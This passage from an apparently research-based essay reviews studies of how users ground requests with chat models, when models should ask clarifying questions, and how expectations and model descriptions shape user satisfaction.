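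According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. This evidence is usually an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next remark that fits what came before. A chat model almost always supplies the last of these. A summary fits a request for a summary, so it looks like evidence of understanding even when the model has written it for the wrong purpose.

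Grounding also explains why people make such rough requests. It often takes less work overall to say something approximate and let the listener help than to plan every sentence perfectly. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave pairs of people a task in which one offered a description and the two repaired, expanded or replaced it until both accepted it. One speaker called an abstract figure "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited correction. A six-word request about a summary would be an efficient way to start if the other party helped refine it.

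How easily people can check what the other understood depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that affect grounding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them, including that people can see and hear each other and can react while the other is still speaking. Email has only the other two, which let people reread messages and revise their own before sending them. A typed conversation with a chat model has those two and also keeps its turns in order, but the user gets no nod or frown while typing.

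When changing speakers is awkward, people try to do more in each turn. A 600-word first reply is an extreme case, because it relies on dozens of guesses before the user can react to any of them. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, by contrast, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump identifies the spout, waits for an "okay", and only then explains where to put it.

### The gulf of envisioning

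Checking is harder still for users who don't yet know what they want. Designers have long distinguished two difficulties with software: working out how to make it do something (the gulf of execution) and working out what it has done (the gulf of evaluation). Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that chat models shrink the first, because users no longer need to find the right command, but create a new one. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a user's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. It has three parts:

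- The capability gap: the user doesn't know how to define a task that the model can accomplish.
- The instruction gap: the user doesn't know how best to tell the model about the goal.
- The intentionality gap: the user doesn't know what output to expect, or how it will serve the goal.

One example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may want a heartwarming five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement party, with some humour and a mention of golf, but has to realise that these are choices before stating them. Ordinary software seldom raises this problem, because someone who clicks "Bold" already knows what they want and can see from the button that the program can do it.

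Seeing a first draft helps people find out what they want, but it can also mislead them. Subramonyam and colleagues cite research in which people fixated on early examples and explored fewer alternatives. A user who has read a general overview of the project may keep improving it without asking whether the boss needed an overview.

The idea was used to describe earlier models, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge. It recommends both interfaces that make output easier to guide and models that understand their users better.

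### What prompting demands of the user

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares a user to a manager who delegates work. A manager has to know the goal, break it into tasks that others can do, judge the results and change the plan if necessary. This takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

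Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it. To get the same email from a chat model, they may have to notice what tone they would have used and describe it.

A second problem is that the user can't tell what caused a bad reply. If the prompt was unclear, the user needs to rewrite it; if the settings were wrong, change them; if the model is poor at this kind of task, do the work by hand; and if the run was unlucky, try again. A colleague could have avoided this uncertainty by asking, "How short is short?"

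Tankelevitch and colleagues base their argument on psychology and other researchers' user studies, and they did not measure the demands themselves. Still, their account helps explain why the same failure can lower either perceived competence or self-efficacy. A user who can't tell whether the prompt or the model was at fault may blame either one.

### How rarely models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted acts of grounding in three sets of conversations. In two of them, WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, people talked to OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, one person played the assistant and another the user. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers on a sample of 30 conversations.

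Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages to the models, while the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the models did. The models tended to say too much instead of asking. They went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Rephrasings and repairs made up about 23% of users' messages to models and 7% of their messages to people.

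These totals leave out users who gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repeating or correcting a request from the previous 30 minutes.

The case against the models is weakened by the fact that the human assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models. The often-repeated finding that models clarify a third as often as people therefore compares models with their own users, who had to judge the replies. The tasks also differed between the collections, so the human assistants may have had less to clarify. The higher rate of repairs is better evidence of a problem than the low rate of questions, which does not prove poor grounding.

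Misunderstandings tended to recur within a conversation. The chance that a user's message was an attempt to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% in WildChat, and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat, if the user's previous message had been one too. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, which fits the idea that an uncorrected guess leads to more failures. But a hard task or a user badly matched to the model would also produce several failures in a row, even if none of them caused the next.

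The researchers then tested whether models ask questions when they should. They trained a small model to predict, from a prompt alone, whether the user would later have to fix a misunderstanding, and used it to select a set of 1,740 test prompts called RIFTS. Depending on the prompt, the right response was a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. Using the predictor to choose which kind of response Llama 3.1 8B should give raised its score to 54%.

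RIFTS measures whether models ask clarifying questions, but no users rated those questions. Some prompts clearly need a clarifying question, such as "I need to remove a heart". But the test also counts a question as the right reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", when many people would rather see a list of causes first. The predictor behind the test was only moderately better than chance, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

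### Poor replies and poor feedback

If models don't ask, users have to explain what went wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they respond to unsatisfactory replies. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, they identified four barriers to good feedback, each with a part played by the model and a part played by the user:

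- Common ground: the model drifts away from the goal, and the user abandons the conversation or starts again.
- Verifiability: the model invents facts, and the user, tired of checking, lets some of them through.
- Communication: the model apologises without asking what was wrong, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- Informativeness: the model leaves things out or changes things nobody asked it to change, and the user replies with little more than "try again".

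Unhelpful replies and short corrections reinforce each other. When a reply ignores the user's correction, correcting the model again seems less worthwhile, so the user writes a shorter message. That message gives the model less information, and the next reply is no better. One participant said that after learning a task takes seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore".

Several participants admitted that laziness played a part, but so did difficulty. One said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Some of the five less experienced users didn't know they could correct the model. One of them explained, "It never asked me to."

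Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which runs on GPT-4o, to see whether a better interface would help. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a change, compare versions side by side, or open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
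| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length of feedback, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Rated quality of the output (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Rated quality of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| Rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

Feedback became more specific and more closely tied to the goal, though the gain in clarity was small enough to be due to chance. Feedback also became longer, but this may be partly because the interface sent each highlighted passage along with the comment. The three ratings hardly changed. Nine participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still lay with them, and the researchers suggest that this extra effort offset the benefits.

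Participants in the study explained themselves better but liked the outcome about as much as before. This is some evidence against the idea that better communication is enough to make users more satisfied, although with 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest rise in satisfaction.

### Why training favours a guess

The most obvious remedy is for the model to ask clarifying questions, but standard preference training doesn't reward a question for the better answer it leads to. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward to count that later improvement.

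Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

Reward for a reply = average of R over the simulated continuations

R = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

To discourage endless discussion, the penalty rises with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

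One example shows how the scoring changes what the model learns. A user asks for a function that uses NLTK, a Python toolkit, to split a text file into words. In reply A, the model writes the code at once, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. In reply B, the model first asks what the user prefers.

Reply A scored higher on immediate helpfulness because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on immediate correctness, since A was wrong and B contained no code. When the reward included the next two or three turns, B scored much higher because the answer to its question led to correct code.

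Wu and colleagues used this reward to train CollabLLM from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They then recruited 201 people online, who each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM.

Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they finished 10.4% faster. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated the finished document between 9 and 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the two models that asked questions rose.

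This is the strongest evidence that a model can make users more satisfied by helping them work out what they want. But the set-up favoured such a model, because participants began with only a rough idea of what to write and had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could stop after a decent first draft. Training rewarded shorter conversations as well as better ones, so the gains can't be credited to questions alone.

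### When questions please and when they annoy

The version of the model that was only told to ask questions did worse. CollabLLM users took 15.6% less time than users of this prompted model, so the prompted model was about 6% slower than the original. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user had a milder complaint about having to repeat information they had already given. Asking a question the user has already answered is worse than not asking one, because it shows that the model didn't use the answer.

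People who praised CollabLLM liked questions that gave them ideas. One valued its "making you think of things you never thought of". Such questions do some of the envisioning for the user, whereas "What tone would you like?" may leave all of it to them. Some users of the original model complained that it agreed with nearly everything and that there was no discussion.

Training a model to ask for clarification more often also makes it ask when it doesn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested this with ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions and 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o.

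How annoying this would be depends on how often users' requests are ambiguous. If 100 of every 1,000 requests needed a clarifying question, CollabLLM would ask 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones at these rates, so more than four in five would waste the user's time. If half of the requests needed one, about two-thirds of its questions would be useful.

Earlier evidence from customer service suggests people don't mind an occasional question. In *Customer service chatbots* (2020), Sheehan, Jin and Gottlieb compared a chatbot that made no errors, one that asked for clarification and one that misunderstood the customer and left the error unresolved. People were about as willing to adopt the chatbot that asked for clarification as the error-free one, but less willing to adopt the one that misunderstood. Willingness to adopt a chatbot differs from satisfaction after using one, and people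 forgive a single question more easily than a series.

Language models have been able to produce plausible questions easily for years. In *Help Me Think*, Mishra and Nouri (2022) prompted GPT-3 to interview people before writing texts such as a short biography or a travel plan. Reviewers judged all 68 of its questions relevant, but only 70% of the finished texts made adequate use of the answers. For travel plans, the figure was 3%. Mishra and Nouri point out that a plan doesn't need to include every answer, but if so, some of the questions weren't worth asking even though they looked relevant. The paper does not report whether people enjoyed being interviewed.

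### Can a model detect that something is missing?

A model could avoid needless questions if it could tell when a request leaves out something essential. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this inside six openly available models. They gave each model answerable and unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with and without a necessary quantity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds apart.

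Given one answerable and one unanswerable question of the kind they had been trained on, the probes ranked the pair correctly 94% to 98% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of mathematics problems, they ranked 77% to 97% of pairs correctly. These models therefore contain information about what is missing, but the probe results don't show that the models use it when generating a response.

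The signal carried over poorly to 423 conversations in which the user revealed one fact per turn. Probes trained on single questions usually indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did. Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, but a program that used only which words the user had typed did just as well.

Kamiński and colleagues then used the better probes to decide when four of the models should ask a question. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random. But the models' final answers were not reliably better than when they answered at every turn instead of asking.

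Even when the researchers let the models ask exactly when information was missing, the success rate was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the probes. They conclude that the main problem is how models use the answers they get, a weakness that *Help Me Think* had also found in GPT-3.

The test probably understates the value of asking questions. The simulated user revealed the remaining facts whether or not the model asked, so a question could only get a fact sooner, while a real user may never mention the boss's decision unless asked. But the result is evidence against the idea that questions alone would solve the problem, and it gives some support to those who blame the models' handling of instructions.

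### When a question is worth its cost

Shaikh and colleagues suggest that decision theory could guide when a model asks. In the simplest version, let p be the chance that the model guesses wrong, L the loss if it does, and c the cost to the user of reading and answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

This resembles the rule for whether a user should state a requirement, except that the question reminds the user that the requirement exists. Answering "What is the summary for?" takes less thought than realising in advance that the purpose matters.

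Compare a short email with an hour of work by an agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Short email | Hour-long agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong guess (p) | 30% | 10% |
| Time lost if the guess is wrong (L) | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Average loss from guessing (p × L) | 18 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Cost of a question (c) | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
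| Better choice | Guess | Ask |
| Chance of error at which asking breaks even | 33% | 3.3% |

The question is more disruptive in the agent task because the user may have turned to other work. It is still worth asking, even though the agent is a third as likely to guess wrong. For the email, the draft serves as the check: the user reads it, sees what the model assumed and corrects it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw people do much the same with rough descriptions, and it works because both parties can easily see and fix the error.

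An agent should ask most of its questions before it starts, ideally all together, because later questions can save less work. If it waits until 50 minutes have passed, a question can save only the last ten minutes. The average saving is then one minute, which is less time than the question takes.

Questions don't always prevent wrong guesses. If a question prevents only a share r of them, the condition becomes p × r × L > c. With r at 60%, asking before the agent task takes two minutes and still saves an average of 3.6. For an email with a 40% chance of a wrong guess, a 20-second question would save an average of 24 seconds if it always worked, but only about 14 seconds with r at 60%, so it wouldn't be worth asking.

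The length of a task is only a rough guide to L. The summary for the boss is short, but an omission that the user doesn't notice could do serious harm. A model without information about the boss can't estimate that loss well, but it could still ask what a reader needs when that reader isn't part of the conversation.

### Checking without a question

A model can also answer at once and state what it assumed. If the 600-word summary had begun "I have assumed your boss wants a general overview", the user would have known to correct the purpose as well as the length. People naturally state their assumptions too. In one conversation that Clark and Brennan discuss, a speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the listener asks whether they mean Joe Wright.

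The user can read a stated assumption in a few seconds and doesn't have to wait, so stating one suits cases where p × L falls just short of c. But the statement has to be specific. Shaikh and colleagues found that models already produce many acknowledgements, such as repeating the request before answering, and argue that these give a false sense of understanding. FeedbackGPT had a button that made the model explain how it had interpreted the user's feedback, but the study tested all the features together, so the button's own effect can't be separated out.

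The model could also offer several drafts. Users can often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it, but they have to read every draft and work out how the drafts differ. One user of the original model in the *CollabLLM* study disliked that it "kept coming up with different options". Several drafts also help only if they differ on what the user needs, and three general overviews could all leave out the cost overrun.

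Controls other than text can make comparison easier. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that generates 30 versions of a text and looks for the main ways the model's internal activations differ between them. A second model names each difference, such as "Formality" or "Urgency", and the tool shows it as a slider. Moving the slider changes the activations directly as the model rewrites the text.

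Sixteen people revised the same kinds of text with sliders and with typed instructions, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On a scale of 1 to 7, median effort fell from 6 with typing to 2 with sliders, and median frustration fell from 5 to 2. The average time per task fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. Participants made slightly more changes with the sliders, so the tasks took less time and effort because each change was easier to make.

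All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider called "Dissonance". "I couldn't think of how to describe it," the participant said.

As with FeedbackGPT, users didn't clearly rate the result higher when communication was easier. The median rating of success was 6 with both methods. Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the sliders overall, which could easily be chance in a group that small. They noticed that a slider sometimes changed more than its label described.

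Sliders of this kind suit style, where people know the right version when they see it. The sliders come from differences among the model's drafts, so a user could use them to make the summary shorter or more formal, but not to tell the model that the boss was deciding on a budget.

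## Do users judge the answer, or how it compares with what they expected?

FeedbackGPT and the sliders made it easier for people to say what they wanted, but people rated the results about as highly as before. The results may have been no better, or the ratings may depend on something besides the results.

If users judge the answer itself, developers can raise satisfaction by improving the model, and users can help by writing better prompts. But if users judge the answer against what they expected, a more accurate description of the model might raise satisfaction as much, even if the answers stay the same.

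### Contrast and assimilation

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna et al., 2020) describes two competing theories of how expectations affect ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an answer by how it differs from what they expected, so high expectations make the same answer look worse. Under assimilation theory, high expectations make it look better, because people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected.

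In the formula S = aP + bD, contrast works through disconfirmation (D) and assimilation through perceived performance (P). To compare them, suppose that P is a mixture of the answer's real quality, Q, and the quality the user expected, E:

P = (1 − w)Q + wE

The weight w is 0 for a user who sees the answer exactly as it is and 1 for a user who sees only what they expected. Substituting this into the formula gives

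S = (a + b)(1 − w)Q + [aw − b(1 − w)]E

Higher expectations therefore raise satisfaction when w is greater than b / (a + b), and lower it when w is smaller. With the earlier weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the turning point is one third. Here is the satisfaction of two users who get the same answer, with a real quality of 5:

| Weight of expectations (w) | User who expected 4 | User who expected 6 |
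|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1/2 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

Quality also affects satisfaction less as w rises. An extra point of quality adds 1.5 to satisfaction when w is 0, but only 0.75 when w is 0.5. People probably rely more on their expectations when quality is hard to judge. For example, a user can easily count the lines in a summary, but needs some knowledge of the project to judge whether it picked out the right points.

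Recent studies support both theories. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) found, in two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, that people rated suggestions of equal quality more favourably when they had been led to expect more. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a study of AI facilitators for group tasks, the people who had been less willing beforehand made up 26.4% of the sample but gave 48.6% of the low satisfaction ratings. That fits assimilation, although these people may simply have had good reasons to dislike such tools. In support of the other theory, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health messages, argues that a description suggesting sophisticated AI can make a message disappointing, while the same message can exceed expectations if it seems to come from something simpler.

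### The same models under different descriptions

Morabito and colleagues set out to separate the effect of a model's ability from that of its reputation. Each of their 162 participants used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of other models from the same company.

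A third of the participants read a page describing the model they were about to use (the matched group). Another third read about a stronger model (the oversold group), and the rest read about a weaker one (the undersold group). Someone in the oversold group might therefore have used GPT-3.5 believing it was GPT-5.

Participants always did the tasks in the same order. They tried to recreate a picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" from CRTW. They had already rated the model before using it:

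| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both scales. Overselling raised expectations only slightly above the matched group's, and the difference could be due to chance, while underselling lowered expected intelligence by about half a point. People seem to have expected a lot of any chat model unless they read otherwise on the page.

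After the three tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group, rose in the undersold group and fell slightly in the matched group. The gap between the groups' ratings narrowed but, according to Morabito and colleagues, did not close. Every group used the same model, but ratings changed more when the description had been less accurate.

The groups also prompted differently, most clearly when making up phrases. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. Undersold participants sent fewer and longer messages and more often built on the model's ideas. The phrases oversold participants submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording.

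The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used. Moving up one level, for example from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised the quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. The description had no significant effect on quality.

Finally, the researchers looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They tested one predictor at a time and put everything on a common scale, so each coefficient is a correlation:

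| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in self-efficacy | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. Met expectations account for 22% to 25% of the variation in most cases, and quality accounts for about 1% at most. The researchers conclude that users rate an answer by how well it meets their expectations rather than by its quality.

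### Does quality really make no difference?

The outcome in that last analysis was the rating after use minus the rating before use, which the theory calls disconfirmation (P − E). Suppose one person reads that they will use GPT-5, expects a 6 and gives it a 6, while another reads that they will use GPT-3.5, expects a 4 and gives it a 4. The change is zero for both people, so quality cannot predict it, even though quality predicts their ratings perfectly.

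The question about whether the model met expectations is a second measure of disconfirmation, so we should expect the two measures to agree. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales, and that one set was about a task and the other about the whole session. These differences make the overlap less automatic, but both sets still measure how the experience compared with what the person expected.

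Researchers could use the rating after use as the outcome instead, but then they would meet another problem. If they calculate D as P − E, any two of the three quantities determine the third, and no amount of data can separate their effects. For any number k,

aP + bD = (a + k)P − kE + (b − k)D

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, setting k to 0.5 gives S = 1.5P − 0.5E, which has no separate term for disconfirmation. Setting k to −1 gives Oliver's version, S = E + 1.5D, which has no separate term for performance. Both equations fit the data exactly as well as the original.

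Asking people directly about disconfirmation removes the exact overlap, but the same person then gives both the answers and the ratings, and someone in a good mood may be generous on every scale. The self-efficacy questions have this problem too. Each one asked how well the participant could do the task with the chatbot, so the answers partly rate the chatbot.

Randomly assigning the descriptions works better because it changes what people expect without changing the model. The lasting gap between the groups is therefore the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion, although the paper reports no statistical test of the gap that remained after use. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. If ratings had depended only on quality, the undersold group should have given higher ratings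 after use.

That same imbalance weakens the finding about prompts, because the comparison of prompting styles does not adjust for the model people used. Oversold participants may have sent short, rapid messages because a weak model kept giving them bad jokes, rather than because of what they had read about it.

The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the combined judgement of three human raters. Pairs of human raters agreed no better, but an average of three people's ratings is more reliable than one person's. I roughly estimate that a typical human's ratings would have had a correlation of about 0.41 with such an average.

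Noise of this kind shrinks correlations. The same calculation suggests that GPT-5's scores would correlate at about 0.40 with the judgement of a very large panel. A true correlation of 0.27 between quality and the change in perceived intelligence would then appear as the 0.11 that the researchers found. Any hidden effect for usefulness is probably smaller, though in a sample of 162 people chance alone could turn a correlation of 0.14 into −0.01. The scores did reflect differences between models, so they were not pure noise.

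The largest effects are hard to interpret because the tasks came in a fixed order. Descriptions mattered most for the funny phrases, which were both the most open-ended task and the last. This may be because humour is hard to judge, or because early impressions had built up over two tasks. The link between met expectations and satisfaction was also much weaker in the study by Liu and colleagues, where no correlation reached 0.2.

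Each participant had only one session. People who use a model for months may learn what it can do, but they won't necessarily be more satisfied. Using a survey of 12,295 ChatGPT users, Colombari, Marimon and Mas-Machuca (2026) found in *Does frequency of use enhance ChatGPT user satisfaction?* that frequency of use did not reliably predict satisfaction once they accounted for what users thought ChatGPT could do and how much they preferred AI to human help.

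### When modest descriptions worked better

In the 2020 study by Khadpe and colleagues, lower expectations led to higher ratings. The researchers told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A control group got no description. Five trained customer-support workers took turns playing the chatbot, and none of them knew what the participant had read.

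| Average rating (1 to 5) | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

In the earlier experiment, using the system reversed the order of the groups, whereas in the newer one it only narrowed the gap. The researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words used in the conversations, so the descriptions seem to have changed people's judgements without changing the help they got.

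Descriptions of warmth had a different effect. People wrote more to a chatbot described as warm and were more willing to cooperate with it, which gives some support to assimilation.

A second study compared five descriptions of a chatbot, from a toddler to a trained professional, with only about 20 people in each group. Only the toddler description stood out. People who read it rated their intention to keep using the service at 4.42, compared with 3.35 for those who read the professional description. In a third study, people read a description without using the chatbot. Their interest in trying it averaged 1.50 when it was described as less competent and 2.95 when it was described as more competent. A company that describes its chatbot as a toddler may therefore please the people who try it but discourage others from trying it.

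A year earlier, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested honest warnings in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* Their scheduling assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time, although people typically expected about 75%. One version erred mostly by missing requests, the other mostly by highlighting sentences that weren't requests.

Before using it, some participants saw a dial showing 50% accuracy, some saw examples of how the assistant made decisions, and some saw a slider for choosing between more and fewer highlights. Others saw none of these. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7:

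| | Mostly missed requests | Mostly false highlights |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 3.86 | 5.85 |
| Dial, examples or slider | 4.43 | 5.52 |

Preparation helped only with the version that people found disappointing. The slider had the clearest effect on whether people accepted the assistant, the dial had a weaker one, and the examples had no significant effect. None of the three changed how well people handled their emails. The gain in satisfaction was borderline and appeared only when the researchers looked at the two versions separately.

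The type of error affected satisfaction far more than preparation did. With accuracy fixed at 50%, satisfaction was 2 points higher when the errors were mostly false highlights than when they were mostly missed requests, while preparation raised it by about 0.6. A user can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request they have to find the meeting and schedule it by hand. The equivalent in a chat would be to make errors easier to notice and correct, which would improve the product and not only the user's expectations of it.

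### Why might the experiments disagree?

Contrast may need a very large gap between expectation and performance, but the size of the gap is probably not the whole explanation. "Toddler" is a much more extreme description than "GPT-3.5", and it was the only one of the five descriptions that clearly raised people's intention to keep using the chatbot. However, Sun and colleagues found that larger gaps distorted judgements more in a study where higher expectations led to better ratings.

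A more promising explanation is how easily people could judge the quality of the result. A traveller can check whether a flight and hotel meet the requirements, and someone reading an email can see that the assistant missed a meeting mentioned in it. In these cases, w in the formula is small and contrast has the larger effect. The wit of a phrase or the intelligence of a model is harder to judge.

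Older experiments with fake AI fit this account, because participants had no real AI help to judge. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles that an AI system was supposedly adapting to them. The description of the system changed how well they thought they had done, but not how many errors they made. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants still believed a fake system was effective after using it, and they expected AI to help even when it was described negatively.

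The source of the expectation may matter too. People have often heard about GPT-5 from many sources, and one poor session is weak evidence against everything they have heard. If they believe that a travel chatbot resembles a toddler, they have no such reason to keep believing it after the chatbot finds them a good hotel.

The way researchers asked their questions can't explain the conflict. Khadpe and colleagues deliberately avoided asking whether the chatbot had met expectations, because the question draws attention to the contrast. Morabito and colleagues asked after every task, which should have produced more contrast, yet the gap in ratings persisted in the direction assimilation predicts.

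These explanations came after the results. To test them, researchers would have to vary the description, the real quality and the ease of judging that quality in the same experiment.

### Admitting a limit during the conversation

A model can also lower expectations during a conversation by saying when it can't answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people, who each rated responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the responses in advance, and about half of those that gave an answer were deliberately wrong.

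One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw either two or four, with or without a short explanation that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction with the refusals was:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Even rare refusals with an explanation remained unpopular. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. So they were judging both accuracy and whether they got an answer at all.

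Contrast theory predicts that if refusals lowered people's expectations, they would be more satisfied with the answers they did get. Nahar and colleagues found no such effect. People also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 when the system never refused and 3.21 when it refused twice and explained why. The low ratings for the two refusals account for the whole difference, since sixteen responses at 3.38 and two at 1.91 average 3.22. The refusals seem not to have lowered satisfaction with the other responses. Ratings of the system as a whole did not differ between the groups, except that people who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the system that never refused.

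The experiment is a limited test of how people react to honesty in a real chat. Participants weren't asking their own questions, so they lost nothing by going without an answer, and they couldn't reply. The refusals also didn't suggest what to do next. A model that says "I can't tell which figures your boss needs; what is she deciding?" admits a limit but asks for the missing information, and people may react to that differently.

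### What failure does to users' confidence in themselves

A disappointing result can also lower self-efficacy, which Morabito and colleagues measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging their three groups gives:

| Task | Quality of the work (1 to 5) | Met expectations (1 to 3) | Change in self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 2.9 | 1.6 | −0.60 |
| Writing a job message | 4.0 | 2.3 | +0.38 |
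| Making up funny phrases | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.00 |

People lost confidence on the task that went worst and gained it on the one that went best. The tasks ranked in the same order on quality, expectations and confidence, which suggests that the product matters. However, there were only three tasks, and GPT-5 graded each by different criteria. Among individual participants, the correlation between quality and the change in self-efficacy was only 0.21, so many people misjudged how well they had done.

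High expectations may make the loss of confidence worse. On the picture task, self-efficacy fell by 0.76 in the oversold group and 0.38 in the undersold group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The imbalance in who used which model matters less here because the same image generator drew every picture and quality did not differ significantly between models. People who think they have the best model available may find it harder to blame the model. The larger drop in the oversold group is consistent with the earlier experiment in which users blamed themselves when an AI "partner" failed.

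Warnings may not protect users' confidence either. Kocielnik and colleagues asked people how much control they felt they had over the scheduling assistant. Those who had seen the accuracy dial averaged 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for those who had not. The slider raised the same rating from 4.67 to 5.62. Telling users that a system often fails doesn't help them fix the problem, while the slider gave them something to try. For the user with the project report, a useful warning would include advice on what to add to the prompt, such as who will read the summary and what that person has to decide.

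## Do better models make users more satisfied?

The user with the project report could wait for a better model instead of learning what to add to a prompt. Optimists expect prompting trouble to fade as models improve, because better models follow more of what users ask and guess more of what users leave out. Others expect users to ask for more as models improve, and to stay about as dissatisfied as before.

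The formula for satisfaction shows what the second prediction requires. With performance P and expectation E, it becomes

S = aP + b(P − E) = (a + b)P − bE

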